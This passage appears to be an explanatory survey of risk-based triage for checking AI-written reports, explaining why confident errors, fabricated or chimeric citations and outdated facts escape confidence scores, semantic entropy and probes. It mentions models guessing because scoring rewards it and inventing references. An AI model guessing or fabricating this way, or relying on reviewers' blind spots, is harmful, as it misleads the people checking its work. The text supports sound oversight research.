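# Confident errors that checking by predicted risk leaves unfound

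## Checking by predicted risk and the errors it leaves unchecked

Triage of AI output means ranking the claims in a long text by how likely each one is to be wrong and sending only the top of the list to a human checker. Reviewers use it because large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write long reports much faster than people can verify them. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) note in *DeepFact*, a study of reports that AI agents compile from web searches, that one report may hold hundreds of claims and that a single claim can take hours to verify. Triage works well for errors the system was unsure about, but it misses confident errors, which are wrong claims to which the system assigns high confidence. These claims rank near the bottom of the list, so they are not sent to the checker.

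The procedure begins by splitting the output into claims, each a statement, citation or step that a checker can judge separately. Reviewers can choose how finely to split. Huang and colleagues keep sentences whole, so one wrong part makes the whole sentence count as wrong. *MetaFaith* (2025), a paper on how models word their uncertainty, splits further and counts a sentence that says Obama is an American politician and was possibly born in 1961 as two assertions. Error rates from two reviews are comparable only if both split the text in the same way.

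A program then gives each claim a risk score, an estimate of how likely the claim is to be wrong, usually based on the model's own uncertainty. Confidence is one minus the risk, so a claim with 98% confidence has a risk of 2%. The reviewer sorts the claims from riskiest to safest and checks down the list until the time or money runs out. The claims the reviewer reaches are flagged, and the rest are unflagged and go out without a check.

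dela Cruz, Hendrickx and Larson (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Confidence-based Check Set Selection*, tried this on tweets posted during disasters. Four language models, all fairly old by now, sorted the tweets by their use for humanitarian aid and gave a probability that each label was correct. The least confident 20% then went to a human, whom the study assumed to be always right. This selection beat a random 20% for every model and every disaster except one, a cyclone in Vanuatu on which the small Mistral model did no better than chance. But almost all the models reached 100% accuracy only when the human checked every tweet, which means that some wrong labels sat among those the models were surest of.

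### A report of 400 claims

Suppose an AI system writes a report containing 400 claims, 24 of them wrong, and a reviewer has time to check 80. The reviewer checks the 80 claims with the highest predicted risk and recognises all 15 errors among them. The other nine errors are among the 320 unchecked claims.

| | Wrong | Right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low confidence (flagged) | 15 known unknowns | 65 correct claims, checked anyway | 80 |
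| High confidence (unflagged) | 9 unknown unknowns | 311 correct claims, passed | 320 |
| Whole report | 24 | 376 | 400 |

A random 80 claims, a fifth of the report, would contain 4.8 of the 24 errors on average. Triage finds 15 for the same work, about three times as many, which is a good reason to use it. Its triage recall, the share of all errors that are among the flagged claims, is 15 out of 24, or 62.5%. Its unflagged error rate, the share of unflagged claims that are wrong, is 9 out of 320, or 2.8%. Both figures are based on the same nine missed errors, but a reader who sees only the unflagged error rate will probably think better of the check than one who sees only the recall.

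*VERA-8B* (2026) reports the error rate on unflagged cases for a model that reads company filings for audit risk. The system handled 258 of 310 test filings automatically and sent the other 52 to people. Five of the 258 (1.94%) were wrong, which the developers could count because they already had the right answers for the test set. The result still fell short of the statistical bar they had set for a deployment certificate, so they issued none.

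Recall can differ widely from one risk score to another. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured the complement of recall, the share of wrong answers left unreviewed, on 720 answers, half of them wrong. Reviewing 144 answers could catch at most 40% of the 360 errors. Ranking answers by how well they agreed with their sources caught 39.5%, while ranking by self-confidence caught 20.7%, barely more than the 20% expected from a random pick. The errors in this benchmark were deliberate edits rather than a model's own mistakes, so self-confidence may not perform as poorly on real output. Even so, given the gap between the two scores, "we checked the riskiest fifth" is not an adequate description of how good a check was.

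In live use the reviewer sees only the first row of the table, which shows 15 errors in 80 claims. A reviewer who applied that rate of nearly 19% to the 320 unflagged claims would predict 60 more errors, and one who assumed that triage had caught every error would predict none. The true number is nine, which the reviewer could not infer from the 80 checks.

A reviewer who checks claims at random can calculate the chance of missing an error, because every claim is equally likely to be chosen. Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, work out how much a clean partial check should reassure someone about a whole document, and the answer is often very little. If a document of 80 claims contains two false ones and a reviewer checks five at random, the reviewer will miss both about 88% of the time. The 80 flagged claims in the earlier example were chosen because they scored differently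 from the rest, so they don't represent the rest. Finding the nine errors, or even estimating that there are about nine, requires checking some claims below the line.

### Known unknowns and unknown unknowns

The names in the table come from machine learning. In *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016) define known unknowns as errors a model makes with low confidence, and unknown unknowns as errors it makes with high confidence. Their example of the second kind is an image classifier trained on black dogs and on white and brown cats. Colour separates the two animals perfectly in the training pictures, so the classifier may learn to use colour alone. It would then classify a white dog as a cat with high confidence. Asking people to label the pictures with the lowest confidence would not expose the fault, since white dogs are not among them.

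*Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning* (Aroyo and Paritosh, 2021) describes the standard practice, which matches triage exactly. A person checks whether a photo shows a cat only when the model has low confidence in its answer.

The boundary between low and high confidence is partly a matter of convention. Lakkaraju and colleagues let the system's designer set a threshold. In triage, the threshold is the score of the last claim checked, so it changes with the budget. With time for 120 claims instead of 80, the reviewer in the example might find two or three of the nine missed errors just below the old threshold. An error ranked 395th out of 400 would still be missed unless the reviewer checked nearly every claim.

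Confident errors are not rare, at least in small models. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) collected questions that three open models of seven to nine billion parameters could answer correctly when asked directly, then reworded the prompts until the models got some of them wrong. Between 9% and 43% of these errors came with high measured certainty. The study covers only errors the models made despite knowing the answer, so it doesn't measure what share of all errors are confident.

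### Calibration and ranking

A better-calibrated score is valuable, but it does not remove confident errors. Calibration is the match between confidence and the actual rate of being right, so a calibrated system is right about 80% of the claims to which it gives 80% confidence. If a perfectly calibrated score rates each of 300 claims as 98% likely to be right, about six of them are wrong, and a reviewer can't tell from the score which six. The reviewer can use the score to estimate roughly how many errors a group of claims contains, but someone still has to find them.

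If a model is overconfident, the unchecked claims contain more errors than the reviewer expects. If only 90% of those 300 claims were right, 30 would be wrong. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on six sets of questions and found an average stated confidence of 88% and an accuracy of 79%. The gap depended heavily on difficulty. Most models were underconfident on the easier sets. On the hardest version of one task, which asked for a person's age at death to within a year, the models claimed a 34.2% chance of being right and were right 9.6% of the time. The average gap is therefore a poor guide to any particular report, which will mix easy claims with hard ones. A reviewer also can't assume that a model is well calibrated because it is accurate or new. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) compared 15 models on 200 questions and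 found that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated and that newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones.

Triage uses only the order of the risk scores. The usual measure of how well scores order claims is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong claim gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

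A system can have good calibration and a poor AUROC, or the reverse. If a system assigned 94% confidence to every claim in the 400-claim report, it would be perfectly calibrated, because 376 of the 400 are right, but its AUROC would be 0.5. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite case. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra picked open conjectures in geometry and forecast its chance of settling each one. Across the 87 conjectures that survived an audit, the forecasts averaged 61.7%, but the model settled only nine, or 10.3%. The forecasts were very badly calibrated, yet their AUROC was 0.714. The model settled 23.5% of the 17 conjectures with the highest forecasts, against 7.1% of the other 70. It made these forecasts before attempting the problems, so they differ from confidence in a finished claim, but in both cases calibration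 doesn't show how well a system ranks its answers.

Even a good AUROC does not determine how many errors a reviewer will find with a given number of checks. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) reports a confidence score with an AUROC of 0.833 on 100 answers, 38 of them wrong. Three of the wrong answers were among the 50 ranked safest, so a reviewer who checked the other 50 would find 35 of the 38 errors, a recall of 92%. A reviewer who had time to check only the 25 ranked riskiest would find 16, a recall of 42%.

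In the running example, fifteen errors fall above the line and nine below it. That split is compatible with any AUROC from about 0.52 to about 0.94, depending on the order of right and wrong claims within each group. Someone judging whether a check was adequate therefore needs to know the recall at the budget the reviewer had.

### Three meanings of "confident"

People call an AI's claim confident when it reads smoothly and without hedging, when the model's answer includes a statement of certainty, or when the claim's measured risk score is low. Only the risk score determines whether triage sends the claim to a person.

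A model can be unsure of a claim that it words smoothly and without hedging. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) uses the term decisiveness for how certain an assertion sounds to a reader, and distinguishes it from the model's own confidence in the assertion. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that training and testing reward guessing over admitting doubt, so an uncertain model produces a plausible statement anyway. Such a guess can read like settled fact and still have a high risk score, in which case triage catches it. Readers, however, respond to the prose. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers and colleagues (2024) found in experiments that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers even when the extra length did not improve accuracy.

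Stated certainty is the confidence a model reports when asked how sure it is, usually as a percentage or a mark out of ten. Dela Cruz and colleagues used it as a risk score with some success, but it can also be nearly useless for sorting answers. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) gave GPT-5.6-sol questions about a set of financial documents. In one condition, the model put its confidence between 90 and 100 on all 123 answers, and 82.9% of them were right. This is a small study from one company, and a later audit found that its grading had marked some correct answers wrong, so the accuracy figure may be too low. But the grading does not affect the confidence scores, which are so close together that a reviewer has very little to rank by.

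A measured risk score can come from signals the model never puts into words, such as the probability it assigned to its answer or how much its answers vary when the question is repeated. These signals agree only loosely with the confidence the model states. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in 30 open models and found an average correlation of 0.135 across individual questions, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) ranked confidence signals by calibration on multiple-choice questions in seven languages. The model's answer probabilities were the best calibrated, followed by consistency across repeated answers, the strength of its hedging words, and finally its stated percentages.

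## How a wrong claim gets a low risk score

Most risk scores come from one of four signals: the probabilities of the words in a claim, the model's rating of its own answer, the spread of meanings among repeated answers, and patterns in the model's internal activations. All four depend on the state of the model rather than on looking the claim up, so they fail when a wrong answer leaves the model in much the same state as a right one.

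### Token probability

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to each token it might write next. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so an answer with three tokens at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95 has a probability of 0.684. Longer answers have lower products because they contain more tokens, so programs usually average the logarithms of the probabilities instead, which here corresponds to a probability of about 0.88 per token. A lower average gives a higher risk score.

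Scoring risk by the probability a model assigns to its answer takes almost no extra computation, because the model computes the probabilities anyway. But the score mixes uncertainty about facts with uncertainty about wording. A model that might write either "Paris" or "It's Paris" splits its probability between the two, even if it gives almost none to any other city. The relationship between probability and correctness can also reverse. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) ran the same open models with step-by-step reasoning switched on and off. In the smaller model, a higher answer probability went with right answers when reasoning was off and with wrong answers when it was on. A reviewer who checked that model's low-probability answers with reasoning on would be checking the ones more likely to be right.

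### The model's verdict on its own answer

Another way to score confidence is to ask the model whether its answer is true. The P(True) method collects several answers to a question, then prompts the model with all of them and the question of whether the most likely one is (a) true or (b) false. The confidence score is the probability the model assigns to "a". A simpler version uses the model's stated certainty.

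Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, asked models for their confidence in their answers to 99 trivia questions. The stated probabilities ranked the answers well, with an AUROC of 0.920 for DeepSeek Flash and 0.959 for Claude Sonnet 5, though these figures are rough because each model made fewer than ten errors. Rewording the request while keeping the answers fixed changed the probabilities by 0.04 to 0.08 on average and moved between 4% and 9% of answers across a threshold of 0.8. The wording of a prompt can therefore determine whether a claim near the triage threshold goes to a checker.

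In the same study, DeepSeek wrote 100 short claims about 20 people and gave a confidence for each. Wikipedia had enough information to judge 88 of the claims, and five of those were wrong. Average confidence was 0.92 for the right claims and 0.83 for the wrong ones. That difference would help a reviewer, but one of the five wrong claims had a confidence of at least 0.90.

### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy measures how widely a model's repeated answers to one question differ in meaning. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, compute it in three steps. A program puts the same question to the model ten times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens. A language model then sorts the answers into groups by meaning, putting two answers together if each implies the other in the context of the question. "Paris"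 and "France's capital is Paris" go into one group. Finally, the program computes the entropy of the groups. In the simplest version, which needs no access to token probabilities, *p* is the share of the answers that fall into a group, and the sum runs over all the groups:

semantic entropy = −Σ *p* ln *p*

If the ten answers fall into groups of five, three and two, the shares are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The three terms are 0.347, 0.361 and 0.322, so the entropy is about 1.03 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). If all ten answers mean the same thing, there is one group with a share of 1, and the entropy is zero because the logarithm of 1 is zero.

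| Ten answers to one question | Semantic entropy (nats) |
|---|---|
| Ten different meanings | 2.30 |
| Groups of five, three and two | 1.03 |
| The right answer ten times | 0 |
| The same wrong answer ten times | 0 |

The formula uses only the sizes of the groups, so a wrong answer repeated ten times gets the same score as a right answer repeated ten times, and both go to the bottom of the triage list.

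The sentences in a report are not answers to questions, so Farquhar and colleagues split a long text into factual claims and have a model write questions that each claim would answer. They collect three new answers to each question, add the original claim, and average the entropy over the questions. With four answers per question, the entropy for each question can take only five values. In the 400-claim report, many claims would probably tie at zero, and the reviewer could not use the score to choose among them.

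The grouping step can also go wrong. A model that was asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service sometimes gave the full date and sometimes only the year. The program treated these as different meanings and gave a correct answer a high risk score. This kind of error leads to an unnecessary check, but it doesn't cause a false claim to be missed.

### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that reads the model's activations, the numbers the network computes as it writes. To build one, researchers collect questions with known answers, record the activations as the model answers them, and label each answer right or wrong. They then fit a simple formula, often a logistic regression, which gives each activation a weight and turns the weighted sum into a probability of error. Scoring a new claim takes little extra computation, but the reviewer needs access to the activations, which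 sellers of closed models rarely give.

Of the four signals, only a probe learns from examples of error, unless a program adds worked examples to the P(True) prompt. A probe could in principle detect a wrong answer that the model repeats every time, if the training examples included similar answers and these shared a pattern in the activations. But it can learn only from errors that somebody has recognised. If the people who labelled the examples shared a misconception with the model, the probe will learn to treat it as true.

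### The errors that semantic entropy is meant to find

Farquhar and colleagues set out to detect what they call confabulations, answers that are wrong and also arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, when asked for the target of the drug sotorasib, one model sometimes gave the correct protein variant and sometimes a neighbouring one. The researchers exclude cases where a model is consistently wrong because it learned a common misconception, where it misleads in pursuit of a reward, or where its reasoning fails systematically. They regard these as different mechanisms that need different treatment.

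Readers could easily miss this limit because the tests counted wrong answers of every kind. Averaged over 30 combinations of model and task, semantic entropy reached an AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.698 for P(True), 0.691 for an entropy based on token probabilities, and 0.687 for a probe. The authors take the 0.790 as a lower bound on how well the method detects confabulations. They also infer from it that confabulations made up a large part of the errors, which was probably true of the models they used, such as LLaMA 2 and GPT-4.

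The mix of errors may differ in newer models. Meyer and colleagues drew three extra answers to each trivia question and found that four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Claude's eight were repeated in all three. An error repeated in every answer would get a semantic entropy of zero. These counts are tiny, though, and some of the errors might not have persisted across ten extra answers.

*Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) similarly distinguishes errors that vary with the prompt from persistent errors, which the model makes however the question is asked. Its example is a medical question that two versions of the same Llama model got wrong. The version further trained to follow instructions consistently gave the same wrong answer. An accuracy test would record one error for each version, but triage could catch only the other version's error, which varied.

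### False beliefs in the training text

Training text contains mistakes, and a model can learn them just as it learns facts. Kalai and colleagues list this cause of error as "garbage in, garbage out". When a model repeats a falsehood that appeared many times in its training text, it isn't guessing, so its token probabilities can be high and its answers can agree when the question is repeated.

How often this happens depends heavily on the subject. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (Tong, Bai and colleagues, 2026) used follow-up questions and repeated answers to sort errors by their apparent cause. Wrong knowledge accounted for 47.6% of the errors on a set of trivia questions and 5.4% on a set about scientists. The sorting rules differed between the sets, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the rules alone are unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

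*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) examines why models trained on contradictory answers tend to prefer the correct one. In its main experiments, each problem appeared once with the right answer and once with a corrupted one, so frequency favoured neither. The models lost their preference for the truth when the false answers followed a rule they could learn. The best-known myths may not be the main danger, given the finding stated in the title of *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths* (2025). Kalai and colleagues also note that later training removes some common misconceptions. The false beliefs that remain are probably more obscure, such as a wrong date that one reference work printed and others copied, because hardly anyone writes to refute those.

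### Outdated facts

Some wrong claims were true when the model learned them. Its training text ends at a cutoff date, and officeholders, prices, laws and medical guidelines change afterwards. *LLMLagBench* (2025) describes a model that gave health advice based on older, less protective thresholds without expressing doubt. Its training text supported those thresholds and so gave the model no basis for lower confidence.

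*Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether the usual risk signals can detect outdated answers. The researchers used dated records from Wikidata, a public database of facts, to label 3,511 questions by whether the answer had changed after each model's cutoff. Across six models, methods based on correctness, uncertainty and consistency had AUROCs between 0.49 and 0.56, close to guessing. A probe trained to predict that a fact had changed reached 0.80 to 0.93. The direction it used in the model's activations was almost perpendicular to the directions that predict error or uncertainty, so an ordinary error probe would miss most of what it found. A reviewer without such a probe can get some of the same benefit by checking claims about things that change often, whatever their risk score.

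A model that has learned a newer fact may still give the older one, such as naming a company's previous chief executive when asked for the current one. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) examined questions on which a model gave an outdated answer by default but could give the current one when cued about the date. After filtering, this happened at rates of 4% to 10% across four open models.

### Guessing without knowledge

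A model can give a specific answer about a fact that it never learned or that appeared only once in its training text. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one from the others. Kalai and colleagues show that a freshly trained model with well-calibrated probabilities will be wrong about these facts at least about as often as the share of such facts that appear exactly once in its training text. If 20% of the birthdays appear exactly once, the model should get at least 20% of birthday questions wrong. The exact theorem subtracts correction terms, which are small when the training set is very large and each question has many possible wrong answers.

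Later training tends to keep such guesses because of how tests are scored. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know". An answer with a 10% chance of being right then earns 0.1 points on average, and abstaining earns zero, so guessing is always the better choice. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined used this kind of grading. They suggest announcing a penalty for wrong answers. If a wrong answer loses nine points, answering beats abstaining on average only when the chance of being right is above 90%, and the 10% guess averages −8 points.

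The usual scoring explains why models guess, but not why some guesses get low risk scores. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for one author's birthday and got three different wrong dates. Those answers have a semantic entropy of 1.10, the highest that three samples can give, so triage would have flagged the claim. A guess gets a low risk score when the model repeats it across samples, as it may with an invented reference or a plausible round number.

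Training can also damage the signals. Kalai and colleagues reprint a comparison of GPT-4 before and after reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards good answers. The model's probabilities on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated before this stage and noticeably less so afterwards.

A model can be wrong about whether it knows something. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) compared the dates up to which models could answer factual questions with the dates up to which they claimed knowledge. The two dates coincided for GPT-5. Llama-3.3-70B fell to chance on facts after the second quarter of 2021 but claimed knowledge until the first quarter of 2023, so triage based on its claimed knowledge would give low risk scores to false claims about the period in between. On individual facts, GPT-5 underestimated its knowledge, answering 76% correctly while claiming to know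 only 38%, which would waste checks on correct claims.

### Certainty against knowledge

In the oddest cases, the model gives a wrong answer with high certainty even though it has stored the right one. *HACK*, the study by Simhi and colleagues that found confident errors in small open models, classifies every error by whether the model has the knowledge and whether it is certain.

| | High certainty | Low certainty |
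|---|---|---|
| Has the knowledge | Certainty misalignment | Hesitation |
| Lacks the knowledge | Uninformed guess | Informed hedging |

Semantic entropy and token probability can help with the right-hand column. Learned misconceptions fall under "uninformed guess", though the name is slightly misleading because the model may have read the misconception many times.

To test a model's knowledge, the researchers asked each question six times, once taking the most likely token at every step and five times with some randomness. They counted the model as having the knowledge if all six answers were right and as lacking it if all six were wrong. They excluded the remaining questions, which were fewer than 6% of the total. The models had the knowledge to answer about 66% of the questions in one trivia set and about 31% in a set drawn from Google searches.

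Rewording the known questions made 3% to 14% of the answers wrong, even when the new wording was an ordinary request for help or a plain instruction to be accurate. For example, Llama named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal when asked directly, but named the Arctic fox after an instruction to be truthful.

Six right answers might still be luck, so the researchers also shifted the model's activations from the average pattern for wrong answers towards the average pattern for right ones. This adds no new facts, so it should help only if the model already has the right answer. It corrected 13% to 21% of errors on known questions and less than 8% on unknown ones. The difference supports the sorting of questions into known and unknown, although most errors in both groups stayed wrong.

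In the study, 9% to 43% of errors on known questions were certain, across several models, two sets of questions and three measures of certainty. Certain errors were a much smaller share of all answers to known questions. Mistral got about 9% of the known search questions wrong, and about 40% of those errors were certain by token probability, or roughly four certain errors per 100 known questions. On the trivia set, the rates were about 5% and 18%, or about one per 100.

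A companion study, *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025), found that 10% to 40% of such errors were above the certainty threshold. It used two unusual prompts, one written as a child asking for help with a school project and one about two students taking a test. The same certain errors tended to recur under both. Of the trivia questions on which Llama made a certain error under either prompt, it made one under both for 27%, against less than 4% for random sets of errors of the same size. Certainty also rose with instruction training. About a fifth of the base Mistral model's errors had a probability of at least 0.5, while about a fifth of the instruction-trained version's had a probability of at least 0.9. A model of 27 billion parameters was at least as certain of its errors as one of nine billion. All these models are small by current standards, so the percentages may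 not hold for a frontier system.

Tong and colleagues offer an explanation for why a model can answer wrongly even when it has stored the relevant knowledge. A question activates several associations at once, and the strongest one can determine the answer even when another part of the question rules that answer out. In one example, the model is asked which musician recorded for Warner Bros. but was not associated with a group called the All-Stars. The correct answer is Rod Stewart, but the model picks Eric Clapton, possibly because its training text links Clapton more strongly to the label.

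They tested the idea with 50 pairs of fictional people. When further training showed one person's association more often, all three models they tried shifted their later answers towards that person. On a set of questions about scientists for which the model had the facts, 57% of errors fitted this pattern, in which something in the question distracts the model. A reviewer can't see these associations, but claims that combine a famous name with an unusual condition seem worth checking.

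### Why repeated wrong answers agree

Agreement among sampled answers is misleading when a model tends to repeat one wrong answer. In *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) calculated how much of the agreement this tendency explains. They used data from *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), in which 53 people ran GPT-4.1-family models with their own prompts, drawing 50 answers to a question in each run. Zhang and colleagues looked only at runs in which the most common answer was wrong. For GPT-4.1 on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions with four options, their figures imply that about 87% of the answers in such a run agreed.

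They then simulated a model that had only a fixed preference. For each question, they counted how often the model had given the right answer and each wrong answer in the other runs. They drew new answers independently at those rates and kept the simulated runs that ended in a wrong consensus. Agreement in those runs was about 79%, just over nine-tenths of the real figure. When they instead spread the wrong answers evenly over the options, agreement fell below 40%.

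Across the GPT-4.1 family, a stable preference explained 81% to 93% of the agreement on GPQA-Diamond. It explained 59% to 78% on AIME, a mathematics competition with numerical answers instead of multiple choice. For five open-weight models, each tested on both sets of questions, it explained nearly all of the agreement.

The study's design can't show whether the contrast comes from the model families, the way the answers were collected, or both. All the GPT-4.1 answers came from many people using different prompts, and nobody recorded the randomness settings. All the open-weight answers came from one prompt and one setting, with 32 samples per run. When Zhang and colleagues let the preference vary from run to run, as it might with different prompts, the simulation produced more agreement than they had observed on AIME. The study also doesn't identify where the preferences come from.

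Drawing more samples won't help triage much. If a model gives the same wrong answer 87% of the time, a hundred samples will measure that 87% more precisely, and the entropy will stay low. Changing the person and the prompt doesn't always help either. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* reports that GPT-4.1 gave confident wrong answers to 28% of the GPQA questions it was asked, no matter who ran them. Some of those questions had ambiguous or mistaken answer keys, and shuffling the options changed some answers, so the model's preference was partly for an option's position in the list.

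Reasoning seems to make a model's wrong answers more likely to agree with each other. Althoubi calculated the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem match, and found that it was higher with reasoning switched on in all ten comparisons. For the smaller model on one set of mathematics problems, it rose from 38% to 51%. The models made fewer errors with reasoning, so a reviewer would have fewer to find, but the samples would be less likely to disagree about those that remained.

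*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) compared how consistently models applied medical concepts across related prompts with how prone they were to known medical mistakes. After adjusting for general medical knowledge, the more consistent models were more prone to the mistakes. Within a single model, however, consistency on a concept did not predict where the mistakes would be. Triage ranks one model's claims against each other, so unusual consistency can be a warning sign when choosing a model but not when ranking its claims.

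### Omissions and contradictions

An omission has no risk score, because there is no claim to score. Any claim-level method, including the one Farquhar and colleagues use for long texts, has to begin by extracting the statements the text makes. Suppose the 400-claim report recommends a drug but leaves out its most dangerous interaction. Every sentence may be true, and a reviewer who checked all 400 claims against their sources could still miss the omission. It isn't one of the 24 wrong claims, so triage recall doesn't reflect it either. To find the omission, someone who knows the subject has to list what the report should contain, preferably before reading it.

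Scoring each claim separately can also miss contradictions between distant passages. If a report gives a company's revenue as rising on page 3 and as falling on page 40 for the same year, at least one claim is wrong, but each can look plausible on its own and get a low score. The 80 flagged claims form only 3,160 of the 79,800 possible pairs among the 400 claims, or about 4%. Unless contradictory claims tend to get high risk scores, a reviewer who reads only the flagged claims will rarely see both halves of a contradiction. Finding contradictions requires a separate pass through the whole report that compares claims about the same person, quantity or date.

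## Fabricated citations

A fabricated citation is a reference to a work that does not exist. It usually looks real, with a title that fits the subject, plausible authors and a correctly formatted identifier, which makes it a clear example of a confident error. It is also easier to study than most errors, because anyone can check whether the work exists.

Language models often invent references when they can't search the web. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (Topaz, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) removed one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked the models to supply it. In 55.4% of the responses, the reference's title matched nothing in four publication indexes. For the five models released in 2026, the share was 35.3%. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate, 10.2%, but it declined to answer about half the time and invented 21.3%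 of the references it did give.

Searching reduces fabricated citations but doesn't eliminate them. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) examined answers from ten systems that could search and found that between 3% and 13% of the web addresses they cited had probably never existed. A reviewer should therefore find out how a system obtained its references before deciding how far to trust them. *GhostCite* (2026), which tested 13 models, reports that fabrication rates also rise with the publication year of the cited work, from 28% for 2000 to 99% for 2025.

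### Chimeric references

Many fabricated citations contain pieces of real ones. İlter (2026), in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, calls a reference chimeric when its parts are all plausible and some come from real publications, but together they describe a work that does not exist. One example is a mostly fabricated reference to REPE, a real method for helping software understand requests in several languages. In the table below, EMNLP and ACL are leading conferences on language processing, and a DOI is a permanent code that identifies a publication.

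| Field | As printed | The real paper |
|---|---|---|
| Method | REPE | REPE |
| Title | *REPE: Representation and Prediction-Level Alignment for Multilingual Intent Detection and Slot Filling* | *Code-Switching Can be Better Aligners*, with a subtitle about alignment at the same two levels |
| Authors | Zhang, Chen and Zhao | Zhu, Cheng, Chen, Zhuang, Huang and Zou |
| Venue | EMNLP 2024, main proceedings | ACL 2024, short papers |
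| Identifier | A DOI with the right prefix for the EMNLP proceedings | A different DOI |

A reader who knows the field would recognise the method and the conference. The year is right, the DOI has the right form, and the citation and the real paper both list an author named Chen. A reader would find the error only by looking up the real paper and comparing it with the citation.

Following the identifier does not always expose a chimeric reference, because it can lead to a real paper on the right subject. Two of the chimeric references İlter found had the correct identifier on arXiv, a preprint server, for the paper they distorted. One cited Self-Refine, a 2023 paper by Madaan and colleagues, with invented authors and the words "with GPT-4" added to the title.

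Searching for the title can mislead in the same way. In *Testing Our Foundations*, Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2027) reproduce a published reference that cites a real paper, *Conversing with Copilot*, with the wrong year and three authors who did not write it. They could find no record of those three ever publishing together.

Models seem to get the author list wrong more often than any other field in a citation. In the test of 26 models, 7,581 responses named a real paper and gave an identifier that led to it. The journal was right in 97.1% of these and the year in 95.8%, but the author list was right in only 51.7%. Typically the model gave the correct first author and invented the rest, so a reviewer who compares only the first author will miss most of these errors.

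Other studies describe similar mixtures. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) reports new author lists made by recombining surnames from the right research area, and titles that nearly paraphrase real ones. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) cites an analysis of 100 fabricated citations in papers from NeurIPS 2025, a large machine-learning conference. Two-thirds were completely invented, and all 100 had errors in several fields, so a reviewer who compares every field has several chances to notice the problem.

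### Whether triage would catch them

A fabricated citation sounds certain, but checking by predicted risk misses it only if its risk score is low. Most of the evidence suggests that fabricated citations tend to score higher than real ones, but that a minority do not.

One simple sign that a reference may be fabricated is that the model doesn't repeat it when given the same request again. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, gave ten models the same requests for references three times. Of the citations that appeared in only one of a model's three runs, 28.6% matched a real work, compared with 88.9% of those that appeared in at least two. A risk score based on repetition would therefore rank fabricated references, as a group, well above real ones.

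Many of the remaining 11.1% of the repeated citations were probably real papers rather than confident errors. Naser used a strict threshold for a match, and 58.3% of all the unmatched citations in the study resembled a real paper but fell just short of that threshold. Triage by repetition can also waste checks on correct references, because a model that knows many papers on a subject may cite different real ones each time.

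In *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) had language models each produce 1,000 reference titles on computing topics and searched the web for each title. They found no match for 46.8% of GPT-4's titles. They then asked each model three times, in separate sessions, who had written each work, and had it estimate how much the answers overlapped. A model should name the same authors each time if it learned about a real paper, but different ones if it is guessing.

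For GPT-4, this method had an AUROC of 0.878. Asking ten times whether the work existed did about as well, at 0.887, and combining the two did better than either. The models tested are now old, and the methods worked poorly on the smallest one. The more recent *GhostCite* reports that models asked directly whether citations were valid had an average accuracy of 38%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

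In one of the failures in the 2023 study, GPT-4 invented a book called *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making*. When asked three times who wrote it, GPT-4 always named Hillier and Lieberman, who wrote the real *Introduction to Operations Research*. The answers were as consistent as they would be for a real book, which makes the invention a confident error in the measured sense. Repeated questioning is probably most likely to miss inventions like this one, whose titles closely resemble those of well-known works.

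Probes do better than repeated answers in long texts. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to find invented names, dates and citations. A Claude model with web search first labeled each name, date and citation in thousands of long answers as supported or unsupported. They then trained a probe to predict these labels from the activations at each token, and scored each item by its highest token score.

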